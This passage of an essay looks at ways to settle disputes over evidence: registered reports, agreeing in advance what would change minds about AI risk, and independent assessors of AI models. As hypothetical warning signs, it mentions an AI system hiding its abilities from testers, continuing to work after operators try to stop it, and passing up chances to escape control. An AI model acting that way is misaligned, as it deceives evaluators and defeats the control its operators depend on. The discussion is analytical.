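Scientists can reduce the temptation to judge a study by its conclusion if they agree on the test beforehand. Some journals now publish *registered reports*, which they review and provisionally accept based on the question and methods, before anyone knows the results. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44 per cent of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the new format for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the difference. But the format prevents the bias that Mahoney found, since reviewers cannot mark down a method because of a result they haven't seen.

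People who disagree about AI could similarly say in advance what would change their minds. A sceptic might agree to reconsider if an AI system hid its abilities from testers and kept working after its operators tried to stop it. A worried researcher might reconsider if several generations of more capable systems had opportunities to escape control and did not take them. Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a way to choose such signs. They ask experts to identify milestones in AI and map how each might lead to others, then look for those that would give early warning of major changes.

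This may do little to make opponents agree. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others. Koçak and colleagues think identifying the assumptions behind a dispute may help observers and policymakers more than the people arguing. Predictions also make it harder for either side to reinterpret an event afterwards.

Evidence from medicine supports bringing in assessors with no stake in the answer. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those sponsored by manufacturers were 27 per cent more likely to report favourable results. The panel that endorsed antibiotics for ulcers in 1994 had no known advocates for either side. But independence was not enough for the 1925 committee on leaded petrol, which had too little time to detect slow poisoning.

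Independent assessors of AI would need access to unreleased models, enough time to study them and the right to publish what they find. They would be hard to recruit, because most people who know the technology well work on it or campaign about it. Fisher and Severini want a broader idea of expertise, since much of the disagreement is about how technologies develop and change society, and computer scientists have no special knowledge of that. But leaving out specialists is also a danger, as the WHO's team without aerosol scientists shows, so a panel would need both outsiders and people who understand the models.

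Clarke and Eddy propose a National Warning Office in the White House to look for dangers that no other department is handling. The Bayesian Investor reviewer thought it cheap enough to try but saw little reason to expect much from it. Garber notes that the book does not explain how officials should rank the new threats it describes against those from hostile states, and such an office would constantly have to make that choice.
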